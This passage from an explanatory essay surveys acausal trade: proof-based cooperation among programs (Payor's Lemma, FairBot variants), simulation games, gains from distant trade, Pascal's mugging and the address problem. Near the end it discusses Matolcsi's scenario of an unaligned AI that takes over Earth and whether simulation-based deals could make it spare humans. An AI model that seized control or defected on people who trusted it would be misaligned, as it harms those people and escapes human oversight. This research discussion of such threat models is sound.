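Critch recommends a simpler route, known as Payor's Lemma. Write □x for "x is provable" and → for "implies". The lemma states that if a system can prove □(□x → x) → x, then it can prove x. The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whether or not it is provable.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If x is provable, the weaker statement in brackets, which follows from it by line 1, is provable too.
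3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the lemma's assumption.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). The system has just proved line 4, so line 4 is provable.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

To apply the lemma, let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Each member follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that, if universal cooperation is provable, then everyone will cooperate". So if that proof exists, every member cooperates. This conditional is the lemma's assumption, and the lemma then implies x, that everyone cooperates. The usual proof of Löb's theorem constructs a sentence that refers to its own provability, but the proof of Payor's Lemma doesn't need one.

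Small differences in design can reverse the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues study DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. CupodBot instead cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into a proof of equal length. Two DupocBots cooperate if the limit is large enough, so two CupodBots must defect on each other, even though they cooperate by default.

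If DupocBot plays CupodBot, the same swap shows that they must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This result settled an open problem, at least for the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use. CupodBot, which cooperates by default, therefore does badly in both matches. Programs that use different methods can also cooperate. A proof-based FairBot and Oesterheld's ε program cooperate with each other, and neither player gains by switching programs.

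### Watching a simulation together

Oesterheld's programs each run their own simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) instead describes a device that simulates the whole encounter and shows both agents the result before they move. Both agents still defect if the device runs only a single simulation, because the simulated agents have no such device. Agents who see a simulation therefore know that they are real and that their move cannot affect what the other agent sees.

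The result changes if the agents at every level of simulation have the device too. To end the nesting, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of failing each time it tries to start a simulation. The chain then contains 100 pairs of agents on average, only one of them real. An agent who watches a simulation can't tell whether it is itself in a simulation that another pair is watching. It gains by defecting only if it is real, and if it is simulated, its defection may lead the pairs further up the chain to defect too. The agents can therefore stably follow the rule of cooperating unless a simulation shows the other defecting.

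Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round. They show that the equivalence also holds for an agent inside the chain that doesn't know whether it is real. The folk theorems for repeated games therefore apply, including their less attractive results. For instance, one agent could defect whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten, and make the other accept this by threatening to defect in all other cases too if it refuses.

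No one can give two distant agents the same device. Cooper and colleagues suggest that their programs with shared random numbers could be seen, very roughly, as each player running its own version of the device, but this again requires shared randomness.

### When prediction is costly or incomplete

In other models, only one player can predict the other, and it has to pay to do so. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who could entrust $100,000 to a company's AI. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and the company split. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. Alice leaves her money in the bank if she can't simulate the AI, but for $7,000 she can simulate it and learn what it will do.

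If the company were always honest, Alice would skip the simulation, and the company would then do better to cheat her. In the equilibrium where they trade, the AI defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Over a wide range of costs, cheaper simulation makes the company defect less, without making Alice simulate more often. In another equilibrium, the AI usually defects and Alice keeps her money in the bank.

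Kovařík and colleagues generalise this to games in which both players would gain if the simulated player could credibly commit to a move. With typical payoffs, simulation adds an equilibrium that leaves both better off.

But simulation can also leave both players worse off, if their cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping a secret. Suppose two partners profit from storing goods in a safe, and one of them chooses the combination. If the other can easily simulate that choice, it can learn the combination and steal everything. The first partner foresees this and stores nothing, so both lose the profit.

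Prediction may also be incomplete. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) assume that the simulator can learn how likely the other agent is to make each move, but not which move it will make. In their example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. She gains $20,000 if it cooperates and loses everything if it defects, and simulating it costs $2,000. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will lend as long as the robot cooperates more than about 83.3% of the time. Bob therefore does best with a robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time. Alice's expected profit from lending is then only $200, less than the simulation costs. She stops simulating, so Bob has no reason to make his robot cooperate, and she doesn't lend.

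Simulation helps again if Alice can choose to trust Bob only partially, with less to gain and less to lose. Bob's robot then has to cooperate about 88% of the time, or Alice will switch to partial trust, which earns Bob less. Unpredictable randomness can also protect privacy. In the safe example, a combination chosen with unpredictable dice stays secret. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard. No known method does this quickly for every large game, so there is probably no simple general rule for when simulation helps.

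The lending example suggests that partners who use randomness are a risk to distant trade. A partner that bases its choices on unpredictable events could cooperate just often enough to keep the other agent trading, and take most of the gains for itself.

### Small contracts between large agents

Large agents may not have to model each other in full if each lets a shared contract guide its behaviour. A contract here is a computation simpler than the agents that sign it. Similarly, drivers who all keep to the left can pass each other safely without knowing anything else about each other's minds.

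Hofstadter's schoolchildren can know that they will get the same answer without studying each other, and agents who follow the same contract can predict each other in the same way. T and S, the agents from the worked example, might both follow the contract "produce whatever your region favours". T can quickly work out what the contract requires in a region rich in time or in one rich in space, without simulating S's history or science.

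A more complex contract might reason about all the situations its signatories could be in and choose a policy for all of them together. For this to work, an agent has to let the contract guide it before knowing what the contract will require, so contracts suit updateless agents.

Critics ask how T can know that S, a huge and messy agent, will follow the contract instead of ignoring it while T wastes its resources. Defenders reply that T can reason about the whole class of agents that might follow the contract instead of examining S in particular. The contract can be written to take effect only if there are enough of these agents, much as a crowdfunding site collects pledges only if a project reaches its target.

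A contract is only a partial answer. It makes the prediction much smaller, because T has to estimate only whether S lets the contract guide it, not everything S might do. But T cannot learn this from the contract's rules, because it is a fact about S. T's decision to follow the contract therefore still has to meet the payment condition. The argument also assumes that both agents have the same contract in mind, and agents that cannot communicate would need some way to arrive at the same one.

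### How far the proofs reach

Critch argues that distant civilisations would reach agreements by writing arguments or proofs about each other, because nested arguments take far less computation than nested simulations. In a review of Critch's essay, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy agrees that abstract reasoning would mostly replace literal simulation. But she is "very much unconvinced" that Löb's theorem and Payor's Lemma are the right mathematical model of acausal trade.

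One of her objections is that proof search is intractable. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, far too many to check, and useful proofs are often much longer. Cooper and colleagues add that if the opponent is something like a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output.

Agents that want to be predictable have a partial solution. A designer can write a program so that its behaviour is easy to prove, and no one has to find the proofs by blind search. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that an automated pipeline already writes cooperation proofs for pairs of tiny programs. Such methods might also work for a small contract, but an agent would still have to prove that its large partner follows the contract.

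Kosoy also objects that nobody knows how to extend these arguments naturally far beyond FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payor's Lemma does cover groups of any size. The folk theorems of Tennenholtz and of Cooper and colleagues cover many other games, but they rely on comparing code or on simulation rather than on proofs. It is obvious what FairBot should try to prove in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but when agents bargain over many ways to divide the gains, two agents with different ideas of a fair split might each look for a proof that doesn't exist, and then both defect.

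Kosoy still expects that a different mathematical justification of superrationality exists. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have tried replacing proofs with probabilistic predictions, but they lost the cooperation that Löb's theorem provides, according to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*. One substitute, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects of its opponent. But NicerBot is not the best response to itself, because an opponent can defect with a small probability and still get full cooperation in return.

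### Agents without each other's code

All the theorems about program games assume that each program can read or run the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues examine what happens when programs see less than this. A player has what they call undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with another that makes any move it likes but looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, every program equilibrium in which neither player randomises has the same outcome as an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. In their experiments with this game, greater transparency led to more cooperation.

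Duclaux and colleagues also adapt DupocBot to use probabilities for which program its opponent is. This version cooperates if the programs that provably cooperate with it have a high enough total probability. Unlike the original, it can misjudge its opponent, so a defector that resembles a cooperator can exploit it.

Distant agents seem to be the worst placed to cooperate, because if one secretly switched to defecting, its partner's belief about it would stay the same. On a causal reading, the theorem about undetectable deviations then rules out cooperation. A defender of acausal trade can reply that the theorem relies on Nash equilibrium, which holds the other player's choice fixed, and that Treutlein's dependency equilibrium avoids this assumption.

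*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that AI systems can cooperate by conditioning on each other's code without following an acausal decision theory, because submitting a different program causes the opponent to respond differently. Two agents with no causal contact can't influence each other this way, so each has to form an accurate enough idea of the other's program without seeing it.

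## Why would finding one partner in a larger reality matter?

Working out another agent's policy without seeing the agent or its code would take a great deal of thought and might fail. Four benefits could justify the effort. The partner might be able to make things the agent wants with few resources. It might have far more resources than exist here. Finding it would be evidence about how common such partners are. It might also know of other partners. Nobody has measured these benefits, so the case for each rests on argument, and most of the figures below only illustrate the arguments.

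### What a single partner could provide

In the example of T and S, each region favoured one value. Trade can also benefit both agents when one region is better at producing everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Imagine a rich region that can produce 10 libraries or 40 gardens, and a poor region that can produce 2 libraries or 4 gardens. The agent in the rich region wants libraries to exist, wherever they are, and the agent in the poor region wants gardens. Building a library means giving up 4 gardens in the rich region but only 2 in the poor one, so both agents gain from trading at any rate between 2 and 4 gardens per library. If the poor agent builds 2 libraries and the rich agent builds 6 gardens, the rich agent can still build 8.5 libraries at home, for a total of 10.5 instead of 10. The poor agent gets 6 gardens instead of 4.

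Distant regions could differ in this way for many reasons. Their physical laws might differ, or one might have more empty space while another has more dense sources of energy. An agent with many quarrelling neighbours has chances to make peace that a solitary agent lacks. If trade worked well, agents would fill much of their own regions with whatever they can best produce there and rely on agents elsewhere for what they themselves want.

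Two things may limit the gains from specialisation. An agent's surroundings probably shaped its values, so it may already live in a good place for pursuing them. It also has to work out what its region does well compared with regions it has never seen. For example, it can count the black holes in its own sky, but it can't directly learn whether that number is unusual.

Agents can also gain from trade because some values are satisfied faster than others. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of a resource and values every unit spent on her goals equally. Bob has 5 units, and each further unit spent on his goals in the same region adds less. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets a value of 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under the Nash bargaining solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, and Bob spends about 3.15 on hers. Alice then gets about 11.3 and Bob about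 3.84. Bob's goals receive 3.7 units instead of 5, but these achieve more because half of them are spent in Alice's region, where nothing had been spent on his goals before.

This gain depends on Bob's returns starting over in each region. An agent that wants something to exist at least once, anywhere, gains nothing from a second region that contains it.

Treutlein also points out that an agent already doing the best it can for its own values often loses very little by making a first small concession. How much trade is worthwhile depends on how steeply the loss rises with further concessions. If it rises steeply from the start, there is almost nothing to gain from trading.

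A third source of gain is that one thing may satisfy two sets of values. Suppose one agent values minds that experience athletic success and another values minds that experience friendship. A dollar might buy 1 unit of either alone, or 0.75 units of each if it is spent on creating a team of close friends who win together. People who take distant trade seriously disagree about how much this matters. Some doubt that rigid aims, such as making as many paperclips or staples as possible, can be combined at all. Others expect large gains because many values concern groups of complex minds.

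Many agents value some goods no matter who provides them. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from the research group Forethought, suggests that evidential cooperation could be a strong way to fund these goods. An agent acting alone pays the whole cost of its contribution and receives only a small part of the benefit. If its choice is evidence that many others will contribute too, it can count their contributions as a reason to make its own.

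### Influence over richer universes

Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that advanced technology could sustain a vast number of happy lives in the part of the universe we can reach. Every year of delay is therefore a huge loss, but he concludes that making sure we reach that future matters more than reaching it quickly. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), the computer engineer Wei Dai asks whether even this goal is too small, since other universes may contain far more resources than ours.

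Dai begins with an idea from an earlier post, that someone who cares about total welfare should have agreed to trade influence in a small universe for influence in a large one. Suppose two agents will share a universe equally, but don't yet know whether it contains 1 unit of resources or a million, which are equally likely. The first agent values every unit equally, and the second cares only about what fraction of its universe it controls. Without a deal, the first expects about 250,000 units and the second expects to control 50% of its universe. If they agree that the second will get all of the small universe and a tenth of the large one, the first expects 450,000 units and the second expects to control 55%. If the first agent is updateless and later finds itself in the small universe, it would still hand everything over.

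Dai accepts that people who care about total welfare may reject this reasoning, so he looks for ways to affect richer universes directly. He assumes something like the physicist Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, which holds that every mathematical structure exists. Some universes would then have far more computing power than ours, and some of those would contain simulations of our universe. Our descendants might escape such a simulation by exploiting a flaw in its software or in the psychology of whoever runs it. The simulators might also release them out of altruism or because they wanted someone to talk to.

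Dai also considers universes that do not simulate us. One might contain a halting oracle, a device that can determine whether any program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do for every program. If someone there asked it a question whose answer depended on our decisions, we would affect what happened next in that universe. Very intelligent beings might also work out our decisions without simulating us step by step. This comes closest to acausal trade, because it relies on prediction. Escaping from a simulation, or being let out of one through altruism, would not be a trade.

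Dai imagines a future superintelligence descended from us using some of our universe's resources to look for richer universes, if it first decides that this is wise. He doesn't propose that anyone act on this idea now. Since no experiment would reveal a mistake in the reasoning, he advises making our civilisation, and the AI systems it builds, better at philosophy.

The argument depends on its assumption about what exists, and no observation supports the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis over more modest views. Even if richer universes exist, how much they matter depends on how we weight them. If every life counts equally wherever it is, they could matter vastly more than ours. Another proposal gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Ours might then already have a sizeable share of the total weight, and richer ones would add less than their size suggests.

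This dispute may barely affect what we should do first. Someone who cares mainly about richer universes still needs something to trade for influence there, and we have only the resources of our own universe. In a well-functioning market, resources are worth what other agents will give for them, whether or not their owner wants to use them.

### What a poorer agent could offer

We would obviously want a partner with a million times our resources, but it is less clear what that partner would want from us. In the library example, the rich agent can receive at most the 2 libraries that the poor region can build. If the poor region were a million times smaller, it could offer only a tiny fraction of one library. The rich agent would also have to work out that the poor one exists and what it will do, which could easily take more resources than the trade is worth.

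A rich agent may also have many suppliers to choose from. It might highly value having a particular pattern carved on a single rock in our universe. But if several groups here could trade with it, they would compete for the job until the reward was barely enough to make the carving worthwhile.

Still, wealth elsewhere can't replace some things. An agent may want one forest preserved in every region, or the worst suffering relieved everywhere. It can't do this in our region, where only local agents can act, no matter how many resources it uses at home. Another agent might want a whole universe of any size arranged in a certain way, which would take the fewest resources in a poor universe. We don't know how common such preferences are, and they might be hard to guess from here.

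A poor agent can also offer a policy of helping others in cases where it turns out rich. Two agents that don't yet know their circumstances might agree that whichever is richer will help the other, much as people insure each other against bad luck. A rich agent that decides only after learning its position has no reason to join, so this arrangement again requires updateless partners.

Finally, a rich agent might help a poor one that cannot repay it. Drescher and Oesterheld both argue that the help it gets in return can come from a different agent. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* gives an example with three agents who reason alike. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. If all three give, A gets $7, B gets $4 and C gets $5, although none of them gets anything from the agent it helps.

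This works because C's gift completes the circle. If agents can help only those poorer than themselves, nobody can help the richest agent, and if it knows this, it has no reason to give. The second richest can foresee that and has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies to each poorer agent in turn. The argument for giving can still work for agents that don't know their rank, or that chose their policy before learning it.

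### Evidence about other partners

Nobody has confirmed that a distant trading partner exists. Such a partner can't be observed, so confirmation would have to come from a calculation or proof, for example one showing that a certain simple set of physical laws produces a civilisation willing to trade. An agent that confirmed one partner this way would also learn something about everyone else.

How much an agent learns from finding one partner depends on how it found that partner. Suppose an agent gives a 10% chance to the view that one civilisation in ten is willing to trade, and a 90% chance to the view that only one in 10,000 is. It picks a civilisation at random, works out that civilisation's policy, and finds that it is willing to trade. This result is a thousand times more likely under the first view than the second, so the agent should now be about 99% sure of the first. Its estimate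 of the share of civilisations willing to trade rises from about 1% to almost 10%.

Now suppose the agent examines 10,000 civilisations and learns only that at least one is willing. This is practically certain if traders are common, but also 63% likely if they are rare, so the agent's confidence that they are common should rise only from 10% to about 15%. If it also learns that the other 9,999 were unwilling, it should be almost certain that traders are rare. A real search would probably start wherever willing traders seemed most likely, so finding one would be weaker evidence that traders are common than finding one at random. Similarly, the agent's own willingness to trade is weak evidence, because agents with no interest in trade would rarely ask how common traders are.

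Greater confidence could make trade much more valuable. In Treutlein's square-root example, if each side's belief in the other started low and rose tenfold, the gains would grow about a hundredfold. But an agent's discovery raises only its own belief, so the full effect would require its partner to make a matching discovery.

### Access to a network

A partner might also have identified other agents, or might already belong to a trading network, a set of agents whose policies benefit one another. If an agent can use its partner's knowledge without any contact, the chance of joining a network may be worth much more than trade with the partner itself. How it could do so is a separate problem.

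A simple sum shows why. Let p be the chance that the partner is real and g the gain from trading with it alone. Let s be the chance that a real partner leads to a network, and G the gain from that network. The expected value of finding the partner is

p × (g + s × G).

If p is 0.01, g is 1, s is 0.2 and G is 1,000, this comes to 2.01. Of that, 0.01 comes from trading with the partner and 2 comes from access to the network. Considering the network as well as the partner therefore raises the most an agent would give up from 0.01 to 2.01.

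Both g and G have to allow for dependence, as in the payment condition, and G should be what remains after the agent meets the network's requirements for members. The sum should also count only the access this partner adds. If the agent already had a 15% chance of reaching the same network by another route, the partner would raise its chance by only 5 percentage points, and the expected value would fall to 0.51. Separate terms for scale and evidence would count the same benefits twice, because G is already larger when members are richer and s is already larger when traders are more common.

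### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You are almost certain he is lying, but he can always name a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the wallet. If you choose purely by expected value, you seem bound to hand it over, and anyone could exploit you in the same way.

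The access sum can go wrong in the same way, because nothing in it limits G. The problem doesn't arise with the numbers above, because they give the agent a one in 500 chance of joining the network, and people sensibly insure their homes against less likely events. But these numbers are invented, and a defender of the search could answer any doubt about p or s by imagining a larger network. Whether this helps depends on how quickly s falls as G grows. The table keeps p at 0.01 and g at 1, and starts with s at 0.2 for a network worth 1,000.

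| How s changes | G = 1,000 | G = 1 million | G = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| s stays the same | 2.01 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| s falls with the square root of G | 2.01 | 63 | 2,000 |
| s falls in proportion to G | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| s falls with the square of G | 2.01 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

The value of s might fall rapidly, because a network with more to give would probably attract more outsiders, and if it divided its help among them, few could receive an enormous amount. It might instead fall slowly, because some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of ten to the power of 120, have very short descriptions. If an agent's prior favours things with short descriptions, the probability it gives to a network can fall much more slowly than the network's size grows. Neither argument settles how s behaves.

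For an agent with unbounded values, even a fall in proportion to G isn't enough, because the agent has to consider networks of every size. If networks worth a thousand, ten thousand, a hundred thousand and so on each add 2 to the total, the total has no limit. The least likely networks then dominate the agent's decisions, and somebody else's speculation about an even larger loss could reverse them. The agent needs a further rule, such as ignoring any chance below a certain threshold. But such rules have problems too, because many chances that are each small enough to ignore can add up to one that isn't.

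An agent with bounded values avoids this difficulty. If no network could be worth more than 50 to it, and s is 0.2, the expected value can't exceed 0.11, so it should turn down a search that costs 0.5, however large the network is supposed to be. But a bound doesn't always rule out the search. With a bound of a million and the same s, the expected value could still reach about 2,000. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how much the agent could still gain before reaching its bound, and some people who accept bounded values think that richer universes could offer many times what ours can.

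Bounded values have a drawback too. An agent whose values level off well below 10^120 computations would hardly care whether our universe can support 10^120 computations or 10^(10^120). But many people who want as many good lives as possible would say the larger universe is at least a hundred times better.

Dai says he is "not sure" whether his own argument is a form of Pascal's mugging. He thinks the analogy is loose, and he isn't recommending the equivalent of paying the mugger. He wants our civilisation to reach a position from which it can work out the right answer. This would initially use fewer resources, since studying a question usually takes less than staking a universe on it. But the same kind of calculation would still have to justify the study.

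The victim of an ordinary mugging can also test the stranger's claim to special powers, for instance by asking him to make a coin land heads twenty times in a row. An agent can't ask a distant partner for a demonstration, so it has to estimate p entirely by reasoning about which agents are likely to exist.

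## How could an agent find a partner it has no evidence of?

An agent looking for a distant partner must rely entirely on its own model of what exists to infer who else there might be, what they want and whether their actions depend on its own. The difficulty depends heavily on how much the agent already knows, and in one thought experiment it knows nearly everything.

### Probes from one planet

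A 2026 forum comment describes a case in which several factions on Earth can't agree on what to do with space. They divide it up instead of fighting or settling on a compromise, and each faction sends out probes carrying an agent that will pursue its values. On arrival, each agent turns much of the matter around it into computers, at first just to work out how best to serve its own faction. It then uses them to simulate the agents on the other probes. By now the expansion of the universe has carried some of those agents out of reach, but every agent knows where the others came from and what their factions wanted.

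The agents can also learn something about each other's surroundings from old light that still arrives from regions they can no longer reach. Two agents might each find that the other's region suits its own values better. They can't swap places, but each can act in its own region as the other would have. Each does so if it judges from its simulations that the other is likely enough to do the same.

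The commenter admits that this setup favours trade, and offers it only to show that refusing to consider trade could sometimes be foolish. Finding a partner is easy here because the two agents had a causal connection before they separated. Each agent is uncertain only about whether the other probe arrived safely, whether its goals have changed since, and how it will decide. The commenter thinks limits on simulation may well rule out trade between universes, where the agents have no shared past.

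### What capable agents have in common

An agent that shares no past with its potential partners can start from what almost any capable agent would want. Most goals are easier to achieve with more energy, knowledge and computing power, and an agent that no longer exists can't pursue its goals. We can therefore expect powerful agents elsewhere to protect themselves, gather resources and study the world, whatever else they care about. Some of them will probably have computing power to spare for questions like how to find a distant trading partner.

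We still can't tell from this what to do for them. An agent beyond the horizon wants energy as a means to something else, and energy collected here is no use to it there. It gains from what we do only if it values the result for its own sake, and final goals can vary far more than the means of achieving them. Evolution narrows the range a little, since evolved creatures will usually care about their own survival and their offspring's. But we can't infer from that whether a particular species also cares about music, or about the number of moons around a planet it will never see.

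### Weighting worlds by simplicity

The agent also has to decide how much weight to give each world that might exist. One proposal treats a world as the output of a computer program and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a world that takes 100 bits to generate counts about a million times as much as one that takes 120. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, as probabilities should. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed this approach in the 1960s, and the resulting probabilities are a version of the universal prior.

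A short program can generate a huge world with many inhabitants. To single out one inhabitant, the agent needs both the program and an address inside the world. In a world with 10^22 stars, specifying which star someone lives near takes about 73 more bits. So any particular inhabitant may have a tiny weight even though the world as a whole has a high one.

Searching through the programs also takes a lot of computation. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, so the agent does twice as much work to examine candidates that each count half as much. There are about two trillion strings of up to 40 bits, and no general method can tell which of them would ever finish if run as programs. A real agent would need shortcuts, such as assuming laws of physics with a few simple equations and reasoning about what they would produce.

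Two agents may also disagree about which programs are short. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other by using a translator, so the length of the shortest program for a world differs between languages by at most the translator's length. But if the translator takes 50 bits, the agents' weights for the same world can differ by a factor of about 10^15. Each might then dismiss the other as too improbable to consider. Giving simple worlds more weight when deciding what exists out of sight is also a philosophical assumption. Simple theories have a good record of predicting what people later observed, but nobody can observe these worlds to check.

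### Learning from simulated civilisations

An agent with enough computing power could also simulate many planets under laws like its own, vary the starting conditions, and record which civilisations arise and whether they help anyone out of reach. If 30 of 1,000 simulated civilisations give such help, the true share under those conditions is probably between 2% and 4%. If none do, it is probably below 0.3%. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss any kind of agent that arises only once in a trillion civilisations.

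Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in a 2026 post that if our world is a simulation, someone is using it to learn about possible trading partners. We live shortly before civilisation may gain the ability to commit itself to deals, which is the period a trader would want to study. The simulators might have other motives, such as entertainment or research into alternative histories, but their simulation would still reveal who ends up with power after very capable AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. Davidson expects the simulators to sell this information to neighbours who want to trade, and those neighbours would then need to run fewer of their own simulations. These sales would be causal trades within a single universe, though they would inform acausal ones.

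Several readers doubted that simulators would sell their results. One pointed out that people produce information useful to others far more often than they sell it. Another noted that a simulation made for entertainment may be a poor sample, because its makers could run an event ten times and keep the most exciting outcome. Simulators might also run our history long after every trading decision had been made, or use the results for ordinary bargaining. These objections weaken the claim about our own world, which Davidson himself is not very sure of. They weaken less the more modest idea that simulation would be a good way for a trader to do market research.

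One of Davidson's critics raised a problem with sampling. Nobody can simulate every civilisation, so traders may have to base their help on what the average civilisation does. A civilisation that gives nothing barely changes that average, so it can receive help without giving any. If enough civilisations do this, trade breaks down.

The reply is that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. Each simulator can then help only the civilisations it sees helping the ones they simulate. This makes free-riding risky, but the average holds only if the simulated civilisations match real ones in the right proportions. If the simulators draw from a model that includes vastly more possible civilisations than real ones, most of their simulations match no real civilisation, and most real civilisations go unobserved.

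### The address problem

To help a particular partner, an agent needs a pointer, a description detailed enough for the agent to identify that partner and reason about its policy. Each bit missing from the pointer doubles the number of candidates that fit it. If the candidates all want different things and the agent divides its help equally among them, each missing bit halves what each candidate receives. With 20 bits missing, there are about a million candidates, and each gets about a millionth of the help.

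The table shows what each candidate would receive from an agent that gave away everything in a region with 10^22 stars.

| Missing bits | Candidates | Share for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^22 stars |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 10^16 stars |
| 50 | about 10^15 | about 9 million stars |
| 75 | about 4 × 10^22 | about a quarter of a star |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about a fifth of the mass of the Moon |

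The problem disappears if one action satisfies every candidate. For example, leaving a forest standing satisfies everyone who wants it left standing, however many they are. The problem is worst when each candidate wants the same matter arranged differently.

The proposal in Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) runs into this problem. He imagines that in some worlds an AI that doesn't share human values takes over the Earth, while in others humans stay in control and settle much of space. The successful humans would simulate AIs that have just taken over, and would give ten real planets to any AI that left its simulated humans alive and free on their own planet. An AI that has really taken over can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to give up one planet for a chance of ten. Matolcsi regards this as basically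 a form of acausal trade.

A commenter, quetzal_rainbow, objected that humans couldn't guess which AI to give planets to. If it takes 100 bits to specify one of the AIs that might have arisen on Earth, the humans would have to simulate 2^100 (about 10^30) of them and set aside ten planets for each. The observable universe contains only enough matter for about 10^30 Earths, based on the commenter's own estimates of the number of particles.

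The commenter put 2^100 at about 10^33, but it is about 1.3 × 10^30, which makes the result much closer. If the humans turned all that matter into planets, they would have enough for 10^29 simulations. Each kind of AI would then have about an 8% chance of being simulated and could expect about 0.8 planets in return for the one it gave up, so the deal still narrowly fails. The 100 bits was a supposition, and 90 would have made the deal look attractive, while 110 would have made it hopeless.

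### Paying a whole class of agents

Matolcsi replied that no single group of humans has to compensate every AI. If reality contains many quantum branches, the humans in each successful branch can use a quantum random device to choose one kind of AI and compensate only that kind. With 2^100 equally common kinds, any given kind controls one in 2^100 of the worlds where AIs took over. Humans compensate that kind in one in 2^100 of the worlds where they succeeded, so the factor of 2^100 cancels out.

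Whether the trade is worthwhile for the AI then depends on how often humans succeed. If they succeed in half of all worlds, each kind of AI gives up one planet in each of its worlds and gets ten planets in an equal number of human worlds. If humans succeed in only 1% of worlds, there are 99 AI worlds for every human one, so the AI has to get more than 99 planets in each human world to come out ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt added that the argument needs neither simulations nor real branches, as long as the AI is roughly updateless and has a reasonable prior. The random choice then covers worlds that might have existed, rather than real branches.

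Another commenter gave a more personal example. Suppose I try to revive a particular dead person by filling a computer file with random data. I will almost certainly produce somebody else. But if people in all the other branches try the same thing, everyone whom any of us hoped to revive will turn up somewhere, and the person I produce will be someone whom a person in another branch hoped to revive.

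Paying a class of agents removes the need for a precise address, but the payers still need to know how common each kind of agent is. If a kind makes up one in 2^100 of the real AIs but only one in 2^120 of the payers' random draws, it receives about a millionth of what it should. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the comments that this error could be huge. He compared the problem to reconstructing the state of a gas that has spread out from one corner of a chamber. Writing down a plausible arrangement of the particles is much easier than finding one of the rare arrangements that would lead back to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, distant humans could invent endless plausible AIs without hitting on the kinds that actually arise. Soares noted that with an error of around 75 bits, or a factor of 2^75, a payer who spent a whole universe could no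 longer buy even one star.

Matolcsi answered with an example of two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. Each knows that one of them is real and the other is simulated, but not which. The simulated one will get ten planets if it gives up one. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet, even though the simulators never copied the real AI or guessed what it wanted. If each gives itself an even chance of being simulated, it expects to gain five planets and lose half of one. In this version, however, nobody makes anything the real AI wants, so it takes a good bet and loses. This is a weaker kind of exchange than one that benefits both sides.

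The example also assumes that the AI should think it is fairly likely to be in a simulation. The commenter dxu used simplicity weighting to argue that it shouldn't. A program that generates a simulated AI has to generate a universe, find a civilisation in it, and then find the right simulation, so it should be longer than a program that generates a real AI directly. Matolcsi thought the lengths would be about equal, because either program has to specify a branch, a planet, a time and a place. Soares replied that if the simulators could have run any of 2^N simulations, specifying which one takes N more bits.

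Soares later conceded part of the argument after Matolcsi proposed a bet on it and the two tried to agree on terms. He accepted that if the simulations were convincing, AIs should be willing to take the deal even when the simulators' guesses were spread very widely. He also thought simulators might avoid guessing altogether by watching for real civilisations in their own region and using one that was about to build a dangerous AI as their sample.

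This did not persuade dxu, who argued that most of the simulators' guesses would then match nothing in reality, so an AI that found itself in a realistic world would have evidence that it wasn't in one of their simulations. Soares agreed that fooling a very intelligent AI in this way could be hard, but thought that observing nearby civilisations would still work. That method gives a fair sample of agents that arise under the local laws of physics, but no information about agents under different laws.

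### Looking where others would look

An agent can also shorten its search by considering where other agents are likely to look. If two people have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place, each does best to go where they expect the other to go, such as the main railway station. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of solution a focal point.

Suppose there are a million possible partners, and each agent can examine only 1,000 of them. If two agents each choose 1,000 at random, the chance that each examines the other is one in a million. If both are on a list of 10,000 conspicuous candidates, and each chooses at random from that list, the chance rises to 1%. If the list has only 1,000 candidates, they are certain to find each other.

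The agents with the simplest descriptions or the most resources might stand out in this way. Soares suggested another filter, searching for agents that can see us and make their decisions depend on ours. An agent that can't model us can't respond to what we do, so we lose little by leaving it out.

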